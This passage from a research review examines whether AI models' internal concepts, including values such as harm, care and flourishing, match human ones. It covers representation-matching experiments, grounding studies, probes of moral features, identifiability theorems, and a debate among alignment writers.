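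Accuracy was also high for some sets of up to 40 categories, but the researchers had picked those sets by looking for categories whose distances agreed across the two models. That requires knowing which picture category goes with which word, which someone with an unlabelled model wouldn't know. The ten-category test also relied on labels, since people had already sorted the pictures into categories such as cats and aeroplanes before the averaging. When a clustering program sorted the pictures instead, with no human labels on the picture side, accuracy in the best case was 51 percent, still five times the rate for guessing.

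*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 sequel by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, made the method work on large collections of individual images and captions. The new version first groups each collection into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their layout. It does this 30 times with different samples and averages the results to get a rough guess of which image goes with which caption. It then uses the guessed pairs to compute the rotation that best lines up the two spaces, uses the rotation to improve the guesses, and repeats these two steps.

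The main measure is the fraction of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner does, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. The average over 21 combinations of vision and language models was 0.154. Among 10,000 captions, that would leave about 1,540 wrong ones closer to a picture than the right one. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, the number would be 6. Vec2vec, which works well on text, was generally close to chance here.

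*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) later achieved a much better result using the same matching method with a different text model. The new model is small, with 109 million parameters, and learns by predicting features, as V-JEPA does.

| Measure | Guessing | Schnaus and colleagues, average of 21 model pairs | Text model trained by predicting features |
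|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of candidates closer than the true partner | 0.50 | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| Right category out of 10 | 10% | 47.4% | 86.0% |
| Right category among top 5 of 100 (first collection) | 5% | 30.1% | 67.2% |
| Right category among top 5 of 100 (second collection) | 5% | 26.5% | 64.4% |

Part of the gap comes from comparing one good model with an average. Schnaus and colleagues' best accuracies in any setting were 82, 62 and 56 percent. But a text model trained on the same writing by ordinary next-token prediction failed to match. This weakens the idea that the world itself determines the layout, since both text models were trained on text about the same world. It helps researchers, though, because they can use whichever kind of model matches best as the readable side.

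The same paper proves something that bears on kindness and cruelty. The averages and spreads of two unpaired sets of points can't determine the rotation between them. A perfectly round cloud looks the same however one turns it. Matching works because real clouds are lumpy, with dogs in one lump and aeroplanes in another, and it should work less well for concepts that don't form distinct lumps. (Identifiability theorems try to state in general when data rule out such alternatives.)

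### How coarse the shared layout is

The original evidence for convergence was modest. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and listed each image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and each caption's ten nearest according to a language model. The overlap between the lists increased as the language models improved, but reached only 0.16, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or poor alignment.

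In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with many more images. With only 1,024, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. For one such pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well on collections of that size, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

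So each kind of model has a consistent fine structure, but the two fine structures differ. Koepke and colleagues checked whether the captions were too short to include the detail. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, and it then levelled off well below that between two vision models. They also compared the full pattern of distances in a vision model and a language model. The correlation was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only each model's three main directions, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest.

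Some similarity scores rise merely because a network is larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the image–caption pairs to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, measures of overall layout no longer rose steadily with model size. Models still became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are, which is a problem for a method that matches by distances. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is itself a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may also be about broad categories.

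These findings are largely compatible with the matching experiments, because telling ten kinds of object apart requires only that the two models share a broad layout, not that they are converging. The critics' results do suggest that the method has a limit, because finer distinctions depend on the part of the structure where vision and language models disagree.

### Several structures that each fit

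The example with three nodes assumed that each concept has exactly one counterpart. A reader of the proposal to interpret a whole world model at once objected that the model may describe the same situation in several ways, such as sorting the people in a town both by job and by ethnicity. Several structures might then roughly fit the same human concept, and the AI might rely on some more than others. Some human ways of categorizing things might be almost absent, depending on how the system was trained.

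Suppose the human concept of flourishing lies at distances of 2, 2 and 5 from health, friendship and poverty. One candidate match in the AI lies at 2, 3 and 5, and tracks whether people are in good physical shape. Another lies at 3, 2 and 5, and tracks whether they are content. The total squared error is 1 for both. If distances in the human and AI models usually disagree by about that much, they give no reason to prefer either candidate, and perhaps neither is flourishing.

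A mix-up between health and contentment is harder to fix than a swap between kindness and cruelty. Adding a few more concepts to the comparison will usually break the symmetry that allows a swap. But health and contentment go together in most lives, so the two candidates will have similar distances to most other concepts too.

Another reader made the related point that abstractions can form a continuum. The proposal's defender replied that this would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. Whether they do form a continuum is probably the most important question here, because a rough match will find the right concept if there are only a few, sharply separate ones, but may land on any nearby concept if there is a continuum. Cats and aeroplanes are clearly separate concepts, but nobody has tested whether flourishing is also sharply separate from its neighbours.

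Philosophers call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose an inner state becomes active at the sight of a horse, and also at the sight of a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses, in which case its response to the cow is an error, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case both responses are correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measuring how activations vary together can't show which reading is right, and suggests studying what the system uses the state for.

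### How much of this carries over to values

The published matches cover at most a hundred kinds of things, such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. One commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis thought it reasonably likely to hold for common things like trees and dogs, which are similar to what the experiments have tested. Even the hypothesis's defender in that discussion doubted that "human values" as a whole form a natural abstraction, and thought that moral philosophy, or an AI doing what people mean, was a better candidate.

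Honesty leaves traces in many places. An honest person's stories agree with one another and with the facts, and other people come to rely on them. A lie that nobody discovers leaves far fewer traces. The most often repeated information about flourishing concerns things that usually accompany it, such as health and money. People disagree about flourishing mainly in cases where it and the things that usually accompany it may not occur together, as with someone who is content because others are deceiving him. Wentworth's argument gives the least reason to expect convergence in those cases.

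A vision model such as DINOv2 has also had very little exposure to social interaction. It learned from still pictures, without interacting with anyone, and its training didn't require it to keep track of promises. A brain-like AI would watch people over time and have to predict what they do, so its layout of social concepts should be richer than that of any model in these experiments. It is uncertain whether that layout would also be closer to the human one, since the AI's drives might make different distinctions important to it.

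The choice of reference matters more for values than for animals. Yu and colleagues found that care was closer to sanctity than to fairness in Llama and Qwen, whereas psychologists group care with fairness. A researcher who matched an unlabelled model to the psychologists' grouping would expect to find care and fairness close together, and might well mislabel both. Using another language model as the reference would avoid that error, but would carry over whatever that model gets wrong about people.

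Emotions may be easier to match by structure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis among Claude's emotion directions tracks pleasantness, and a perceptual learner that had to predict how people behave might well have a similar axis. But if the layout of unpleasant emotions roughly mirrors the layout of pleasant ones, a match could fit well and still swap joy and misery. The truth probes that Canavan and colleagues trained without labels had the same ambiguity.

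One outside example, such as a clear case of somebody in pain, would be enough to settle a question like that. A few examples generally help a great deal. With up to 100 known pairs, the 2026 method of Schnaus and colleagues did far better than earlier methods given the same pairs, because the shared layout supplied much of what the examples left out. A researcher working on a brain-like AI would probably have that many pairs. A system that hears people talk would quickly supply a hundred pairs of words and scenes, though most would be for words like "dog".

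## How far concepts learned from text match human ones

A direction for "harm" in a language model could work on every new batch of sentences and still represent a different concept from the human one. Theories of grounded cognition hold that people understand words partly by reusing perception, action and feeling. If so, a system that learned words only from other words has missed part of their meaning.

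However, people with bodies wrote the text. Someone who burns a hand may write about snatching it away, running cold water over it and being more careful next time. A network trained to predict such passages will learn that burns hurt and that people avoid them. Text presumably captures more of an experience when people can describe it well. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues for separating the sensations people can describe precisely from those they can't.

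### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how closely concepts learned from text match human ones. They had four language models rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales that already had human ratings. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, including interoception (sensing one's own body from inside), and five covered actions with different parts of the body. The researchers asked how human beings experience each word because their first prompts produced replies that the model had no body.

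GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness put the words in nearly the same order as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was lower for touch (0.76) and for actions of the hand and arm (0.66). Since people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They also treated each word's ratings as coordinates and correlated the distances between words in a model's ratings with the distances in a person's.

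| Kind of feature | Scales with no detectable shortfall, GPT-4 | The same, all four models | Average layout correlation, OpenAI models | Average layout correlation, Google models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. In the OpenAI models, the sensory layout matched the human one almost as closely as the non-sensorimotor layout did, and only the motor layout was much worse. The motor result seems milder when the models are compared with how well two people agree. By that measure, GPT-4 fell short by at most 0.36 standard deviations on any motor scale, while its largest shortfall was 1.11, for hearing.

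Interoception matters most for values, because pain and distress are partly bodily. GPT-3.5 fell short there by 1.84 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.11, so GPT-4 nearly matched people on which words they connect with bodily sensation.

Some of the agreement may come from memorisation, since the human ratings were public before developers trained these models. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used simple word vectors instead of large models partly to avoid this problem. But memorisation wouldn't explain why agreement is lower for motor features, because those ratings were public too.

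GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales that correlate most strongly with vision in human ratings, and this relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the gains. It accounted for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Images probably don't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4 also closed almost the entire gap with human ratings for taste, which barely correlates with vision.

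All four models date from 2023. Xu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, which performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) later tested 21 models on 751 nouns and 14 scales, including emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

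### Knowing about a feeling without bringing it up

Chlapanis and colleagues got a very different result when they asked the same models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensorimotor, internal states and emotion, social, and verbal association. For "art", a feeling of awe would count as an internal state. For each word, they compared how often each kind appeared in a model's answers and in people's.

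The correlation between the models and people was never above 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same problem, and larger models were not reliably better. People had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the agreement, but a second experiment based on a different human study gave similar figures of 0.33 and 0.91.

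The few words someone lists for a concept don't capture all of it, and the models do seem to contain information about feeling. In two Gemma models, the best-matching sparse autoencoder features correlated with most of the human rating scales at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes higher than the model's own ratings did. Picking the best match from many candidates inflates these figures. Still, a researcher looking for a feature that tracks emotion could expect to find something. The lists are more worrying for anyone who relies on a model to consider people's feelings when nobody has mentioned them.

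### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others say, so they provide a human test of learning through language. Older work described their use of visual words as "verbalism". According to *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*, the psychologist Cutsforth thought such words cut blind children's thinking off from experience and seriously impaired their development. Later studies gave a much more favourable picture.

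Blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to research reviewed in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

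The gaps are in details that people seldom mention. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting the foods into groups. Similarly, the language models rated emotion well but seldom listed it. Both the blind participants and the models could give facts learned through language when asked, but used them less spontaneously.

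The comparison is limited because blind people have bodies, feelings and all their other senses, so language fills only one gap in their experience. *Embodied language of emotions* compared blind and sighted Italians' answers about which parts of the body go with which emotions. All the groups' answers correlated with one another above 0.79. A model of Italian word statistics correlated somewhat better with the answers of people blind from birth (0.38) than with those of sighted people (0.29), but it missed most of what the groups agreed on. The missing part may come from having a body, or from patterns in language that a larger model would pick up.

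### Harm, care and dignity

"Harm" covers both a broken arm and a ruined reputation. A reputation consists largely of what people say about someone, so text is close to first-hand evidence about it. Text also describes the causes and effects of a broken arm very well. It is probably less informative about how much worse one pain is than another, and about the pain of animals and infants, who can't write about it.

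Care includes a feeling of concern, physical acts such as feeding someone or changing a bandage, and duties that people can put into words. Yu and colleagues found that Llama has separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, so a model trained on text can at least distinguish two things that care responds to.

Dignity seems the most social and verbal of the three, since it involves rank, consent, rights and forms of address. But humiliation is also a feeling, and people may feel humiliated before they can say which rule the other person broke. A model that has learned the rules could still miss a new kind of insult that breaks none of them.

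If text conveys degree least well, a text-trained model should distinguish harm from care more easily than serious harm from minor harm. One study tested both distinctions.

### Moral indifference inside models

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, argue that language models lack many of the moral distinctions people make. The researchers, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started with about 251,000 human judgments of everyday actions. They gave each action a score between 0 and 1 on ten moral categories, which were the virtue and vice sides of the five moral foundations. For a harmful action, the score is

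$$m_{\text{harm}} = \frac{|j|}{2}\times\frac{c}{4},$$

where $j$ runs from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) and $c$, from 0 to 4, records how widely people would agree. A very bad action that nearly everyone condemns scores 1. A moderately bad one, with $j = -1$ and $c = 2$, scores 0.25.

They then added the words "is morally" to the end of about 16,000 of the actions, ran them through 23 open models, and compared the activations with the human scores in four ways.

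- **Opposites.** They averaged the activations for typical virtues and typical vices and took the cosine between the averages. In the middle layers, it often exceeded 0.5. The gpt-oss-120b models did better, with averages across layers below zero.
- **Degree.** They tested whether an action's closeness to the typical example of its category followed the human score. The rank correlation stayed below 0.55 even at the best layer.
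- **Spontaneous grouping.** A clustering program found groups that partly matched virtue, vice and neutral, with a score of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the five foundations, the score was below 0.15.
- **Readout.** Linear probes tried to predict all ten scores. The best result was an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

Base models, assistants and models trained specially for safety all gave similar results, and larger models did no better.

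The result for opposites is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems. Care and harm are about the same subject, so their averages may well be close even in a model that never confuses them. Suppose care averages (2, 1) and harm averages (2, −1), where the first coordinate represents whether somebody's welfare is at stake and the second whether the person gains or loses. The cosine is 0.6, yet the second coordinate separates the two perfectly.

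The readout test also puts large models at a disadvantage, because adjusted $R^2$ includes a penalty that grows with the number of values in each activation. With 10,000 test sentences, for example, an ordinary $R^2$ of 0.5 becomes 0.15 for a model with 4,096 values per activation and −1.77 for one with 8,192. The penalty guards against overfitting, but testing on new sentences already does that. Each action's score also came from only one annotator, and the study doesn't report how well a second person would have predicted it. The weak results on degree may therefore partly reflect noisy human scores.

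The probes did relatively well on care and harm and worst on sanctity and degradation. A contrast between bodily and verbal concepts doesn't explain this difference, because sanctity is closely tied to disgust and harm often involves pain, and both are bodily.

### Repairing the features

Li and colleagues then repaired one of the models, Qwen3-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, using only moral scenarios, and selected the features that correlated with a single moral domain, which made up 0.2 to 1.7 percent of the total. They retrained only these features to follow the human scores, separate opposites, and rank worse actions above milder ones. They then added a small amount of the autoencoder's output to the model's activations, one layer at a time, as the model answered questions.

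The questions were 1,000 Chinese prompts designed to draw out bad answers. Another AI, Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared the repaired model's answers with the original's. The repaired model won 75.4 percent of the comparisons with the best layer, and more than 60 percent whichever layer was used.

That is a large effect for a small intervention, and it carried over from English moral judgments to Chinese prompts. But the original model already got full marks on 908 of the 1,000 prompts, and the best repaired version got full marks on 953, so many of the wins were probably preferences between two perfect answers. The autoencoder was also trained only on moral scenarios, so adding its output may have helped by making morality more prominent, whether or not the retrained features matched human distinctions any better. The features changed only modestly, with the similarity between opposing categories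 falling from about −0.1 to −0.2.

### Cultivating values or correcting them

Li and colleagues consider their own repair second best. They argue that human morality grew out of the need to survive and cooperate in groups, while a language model's concepts come from text. In their view, correcting the model afterwards makes it imitate the structure of human morality without the experience behind it, so they want new architectures and training methods that would cultivate values from the start.

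The paper's experiments don't support this conclusion very well. They tested a correction, which improved the model's answers, but they didn't test cultivating values. The similarity between base models and safety-trained ones suggests that current training leaves the internal layout mostly unchanged, but it doesn't imply that a later correction must fail. "Indifference" is also a misleading name, because the tests measure what a model represents rather than what it cares about.

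If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI would be callous by default, raising it among people might refine its concept of harm without making it object to causing harm.

### Whether human feeling is the right standard

Byrnes doubts that a concept without human feelings behind it would be enough. In his 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". To judge whether a strange situation counts as flourishing, people imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel. An AI could learn the concept without having those feelings.

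Millidge, who posts as beren, replied in the comments that the morality that matters for alignment comes less from innate feeling than from culture, and that people extend it through explicit reasoning. He argues that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer without objecting, although they had the same social instincts as people today. He thinks few people felt utilitarianism's concern for everyone's welfare before the 18th century, and that some now feel it strongly because they have absorbed utilitarian ideas.

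On this view, the verbal, reflective morality in human writing may be a better target than ordinary human feeling. Millidge says he would rather the world were ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly selected human. He still wants to transfer the morality people have expressed in words to a value function, so that the AI feels it "viscerally", and he thinks understanding human compassion would help.

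In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the AI safety researcher known as davidad goes further and proposes that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models came to grasp what it means to be good instead of just mirroring human values. If so, a mismatch with human ratings could sometimes mean that the model's concept is better than the raters', but it would be hard to tell such improvements from errors.

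Byrnes agrees that today's language models are "basically fine" and thinks this is mostly because they imitate human writing. He expects later systems to learn without that kind of imitation, and reinforcement learning to gain influence even if imitation remains. He also thinks innate drives make people want to absorb culture, especially from those they admire, and that a brain-like AI might lack those drives.

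He also denies that universal compassion is so unnatural. Moral movements draw on feelings people already have, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, and nobody campaigns for something arbitrary, such as trees having an even number of leaves. The history of slavery partly fits both accounts. Sympathy alone didn't end slavery, but abolitionists appealed to their readers' sympathy as well as to principle.

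Another commenter guessed that Byrnes's moral judgments, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. The commenter also predicted, with only 70 percent confidence, that most people would be closer to Byrnes than to Claude after much longer reflection, because people share innate reward signals. Byrnes told Millidge that he might have been thinking about this part of his post "kinda wrong" and might write a follow-up.

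## Whether perception and action pin concepts down more firmly

A language model learns from what people noticed and wrote down, while a learner that can act can also test its guesses. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever someone claps and flips a switch at the same moment. Watching won't reveal which of the two turns on the lamp, but a learner with hands can flip the switch without clapping. The case for grounding is that this holds more generally, so a learner's data should better determine the concepts it can test by acting, and the learner should be harder to fool about them.

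*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) applies the idea to the choice of concepts, suggesting that good causal variables are those that some action can control without directly changing most of the others. By this standard, a cup's position is a good variable and a blend of its position and colour is a bad one, because a hand can move the cup without changing its colour.

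The mathematical version of the argument concerns identifiability, the property that the data and assumptions fix the underlying concepts up to harmless relabelling.

### Two descriptions of the same lives

Suppose people's lives vary in health, $h$, and companionship, $c$. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One network might describe every life by $h$ and $c$. Another might use

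$$u = \frac{h+c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h-c}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. Here $u$ is roughly how well off someone is overall, and $v$ is whether they have more health than company. Like $h$ and $c$, these are independent bell curves with standard deviation 1, because the cloud of points is round and looks the same from every angle. Any set of observations that fits one description fits the other equally well.

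Now the learner gives someone a medicine that raises health by 1 and does not change companionship. In the first description, the person moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). In the second, the person moves to (0.71, 0.71), so both numbers change. A learner that expects its actions to change one thing at a time will prefer the first description.

That expectation may be wrong. A stay on a friendly hospital ward might raise health and companionship by 0.71 each. In the second description, this is a move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the learner would conclude that overall wellbeing is a basic factor and health is not.

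With labels, it hardly matters which description the network uses. A linear probe trained to find health in the second network would learn the weights 0.71 and 0.71, since $0.71u + 0.71v = h$. The second network also has a single number for something like flourishing, which the first has only as a direction. The description matters more when labels are scarce, because a searcher only has to try each node if every node stands for one factor, but has endless directions to try if the network mixes its factors.

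### What observation alone cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't special to bell curves. Let $z$ be a list of two or more independent factors, so that

$$p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i).$$

Then there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. A learner that receives only observations can't tell whether it has found the true factors or a scramble of them. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly over a square, turning the square would be detectable because the corners would move, but more complicated scrambles leave the square evenly filled.

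The theorem assumes that the learner sees separate snapshots, with no labels, actions or order in time, and that it has no built-in preference for some descriptions over others. A factor could be a value or a position, but the data wouldn't be enough to identify either.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. They caution that real data may have structure that a learner with a suitable built-in preference could exploit. A camera-trained learner could therefore still succeed despite the theorem, but it would need more than a large amount of visual data.

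### Interventions, time and a second sense

A perfect intervention sets a factor to some value regardless of what normally influences that factor. For example, poor people almost never live in penthouses, but if someone handed out penthouses at random, new combinations of income and housing would appear in the data. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) used such changes in which combinations are possible to prove that perfect interventions identify factors up to their order and scale. Imperfect interventions, which only nudge a factor, leave it mixed with a few others. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), one perfect intervention on each of two linked factors can be enough to identify them, even if nobody records which intervention changed which factor.

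Time helps too, though less. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for nearby moments while keeping its outputs spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud. Suppose the true factors are independent bell curves, and each has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value a moment later. If an output contains a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares of variance $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then its correlation across moments is

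$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear output scores 0.9 and a quadratic one 0.81. Training for similarity therefore removes any nonlinearity, and the network recovers the factors up to a rotation. A linear probe can then find the factors, but the 45-degree ambiguity remains. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they considered, only those with bell-shaped factors guarantee this recovery.

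They tested the method on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the arm's positions varied at random, a linear map recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals, the $R^2$ for predicting the network's representation from the true angles never exceeded 0.5. Predicting the angles from the representation, as someone searching for concepts would, worked better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for each joint at the best spacing between frames. Still, the results are a difficulty for the argument that action pins concepts down more firmly, because a brain-like AI trained by reward would be goal-directed, and a goal-directed agent keeps returning to the same few kinds of situation.

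Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) showed in *I Act Therefore I Am* that sufficiently varied actions can remove the remaining rotation. Their theorem assumes that each factor's next value depends on the previous state, the action and some independent noise, and that observations reveal the whole state. With $d$ factors, the learner needs at least $2d+1$ actions whose effects differ in the right ways, so two factors require at least 5 actions and a thousand require at least 2,001. An action may change several factors at once, as long as each factor has its own pattern of changes across the full set of actions.

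In simulations, the average correlation between learned and true factors rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. The experiments also included older methods without this guarantee. In one visual task, a decoder recovered nearly all of the state from an older method's network ($R^2$ of 0.989), but the network's individual numbers matched the true factors poorly, with an average correlation of 0.485. The network stored the factors mixed together, like the network that stored $u$ and $v$.

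The new method also helped with unfamiliar robot bodies. Liu and colleagues trained it on video from three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Its predictions 20 steps ahead still had an $R^2$ above 0.90, while the older methods' predictions deteriorated much more. Advocates of grounding have this kind of robustness in mind, where a model learns how actions work and not only how one robot looks.

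Having actions available isn't enough if the learner rarely varies them. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) proved that errors about what would have happened under a different action can be amplified in inverse proportion to the weakest variation in the learner's actions, so halving that variation doubles the possible amplification.

Training on a second kind of data can partly replace action. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that training on two kinds of data, such as images and sound, can isolate the block of factors they share, although those factors may stay mixed together. The paper's experiments included images paired with text, so language can be one of the two. An AI that watched people and heard them discuss whether someone had been treated fairly might isolate whatever the scenes and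 the talk had in common. A language model trained on video could do this, but a robot trained without language couldn't.

Some of the benefit may come from having to adapt rather than from having a body. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well enough under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This would include a language model that adapted that well. The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices, but not how to find it in the agent's activations.

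### What next-token prediction fixes

Text has its own identifiability theorems. A language model turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ at its last layer, and compares this with a list $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big).$$

If $f(x)$ is (2, 1) and $g(y)$ is (1, 3), the token scores 2 + 3 = 5. A second model could double the first number for every text and halve the first number for every token. Its lists would be (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), which still give a score of 5. The two models would make identical predictions with different internal numbers.

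Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that if models make identical predictions, the part of $f(x)$ that affects those predictions can differ between them only by a linear map like this one. The rest of $f(x)$ can differ in any way. Under a further technical condition, it follows that certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none. One of these properties is that a linear probe can read the answer to a question from the text's activations, meaning that it reproduces the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if the question came after the text.

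Marconato and colleagues use the example of asking whether a text is in English, but "Does anyone in this text get hurt?" would also fit the definition. The theorem doesn't assume any hidden factors, so nobody has to vary harm on its own, or even decide whether it is a basic factor. This makes the theorem easier to apply to values than the theorems about action. But it concerns the answer the model predicts, which may differ from the true one.

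*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) names this distinction. A representation is statistically identifiable if different training runs agree on it, and structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors behind the data. Two language models could agree perfectly about who is being hurt and still be wrong, because both had absorbed the same blind spot from the people who wrote their training text. Marconato and colleagues proved a result about statistical identifiability, and Liu and colleagues proved one about structural identifiability.

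Marconato and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the models share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions, whereas real models' predictions are only similar. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.99999. The probabilities are almost equal, but the log-odds, which depend directly on the internal numbers, are 6.9 and 11.5. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses a similar limit in a proof, where predictions approach certainty and the measured difference between two models' outputs shrinks to zero.

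The theorem's formula also covers only the last layer, a limit that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes for a related definition of linear concepts. The survey also describes work on six behaviours, including sycophancy and truthfulness, in a 28-layer model, where probing and steering worked best at the 15th layer.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tries to connect text models to hidden factors. Its theorem states that a language model's activations linearly encode the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text, provided that training is ideal and the text very nearly determines the concepts behind it. The second condition is plausible for grammar but less so for a character's sincerity. The tests in a related paper, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), use pairs such as adjective and adverb, English and French, or country and capital, none of which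 involves a value.

| What the learner receives | What the theorem fixes | Could a value be one of the factors? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate snapshots | Nothing, without built-in preferences | Yes, but the data won't single it out |
| Nearby moments | All factors up to a rotation, if they are independent and bell-shaped | Doubtful, since values seldom vary independently of other things |
| A perfect intervention on each factor | Each factor, up to order and scale | Only if something can change the value alone |
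| Enough varied actions | Each factor, up to order and rescaling | Possibly, if observations reveal it |
| Two senses | The block of factors they share | Yes, though other factors may be mixed in |
| Text | The last layer's numbers, up to a linear map | No factors involved; any question the model answers in words will do |

### Separate factors in the brains of monkeys

Some evidence suggests that brains do settle on particular factors. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared a β-VAE with 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain, recorded while the monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. A β-VAE is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, under a penalty that pushes the numbers to be independent.

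Single neurons matched single numbers in the network. One neuron's responses followed the network's number for gender, and another's followed its number for smiling. This network matched the neurons better than any of the rival models did. When the researchers randomly mixed the neurons' responses together, the match fell sharply, although the mixtures carried much the same information. So the neurons apparently line up with particular axes rather than with rotated versions of them.

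The evidence from human labels was weaker. 300 people chose a label from 17 options for each of the network's 11 numbers, and on average 32 percent chose the most popular label, compared with about 12 percent by chance. Agreement was 70.5 percent for one number but 10.9 percent for another, so a number may match a neuron well and still have no obvious name.

In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) extended the approach to human brain scans. Human raters could interpret most of the factors their network learned from faces, and the factors predicted brain responses well.

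These results support the idea that perception yields separate factors, but they don't show that action is responsible. The monkeys only looked at photographs during the recordings, and the network never acts. The β-VAE is one of the six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested, so it must have succeeded on faces because its bias toward independent numbers happened to suit them. A monkey's brain may have a similar bias, but nobody knows whether that bias would also suit a concept like kindness.

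### Whether brain-like vision is harder to fool

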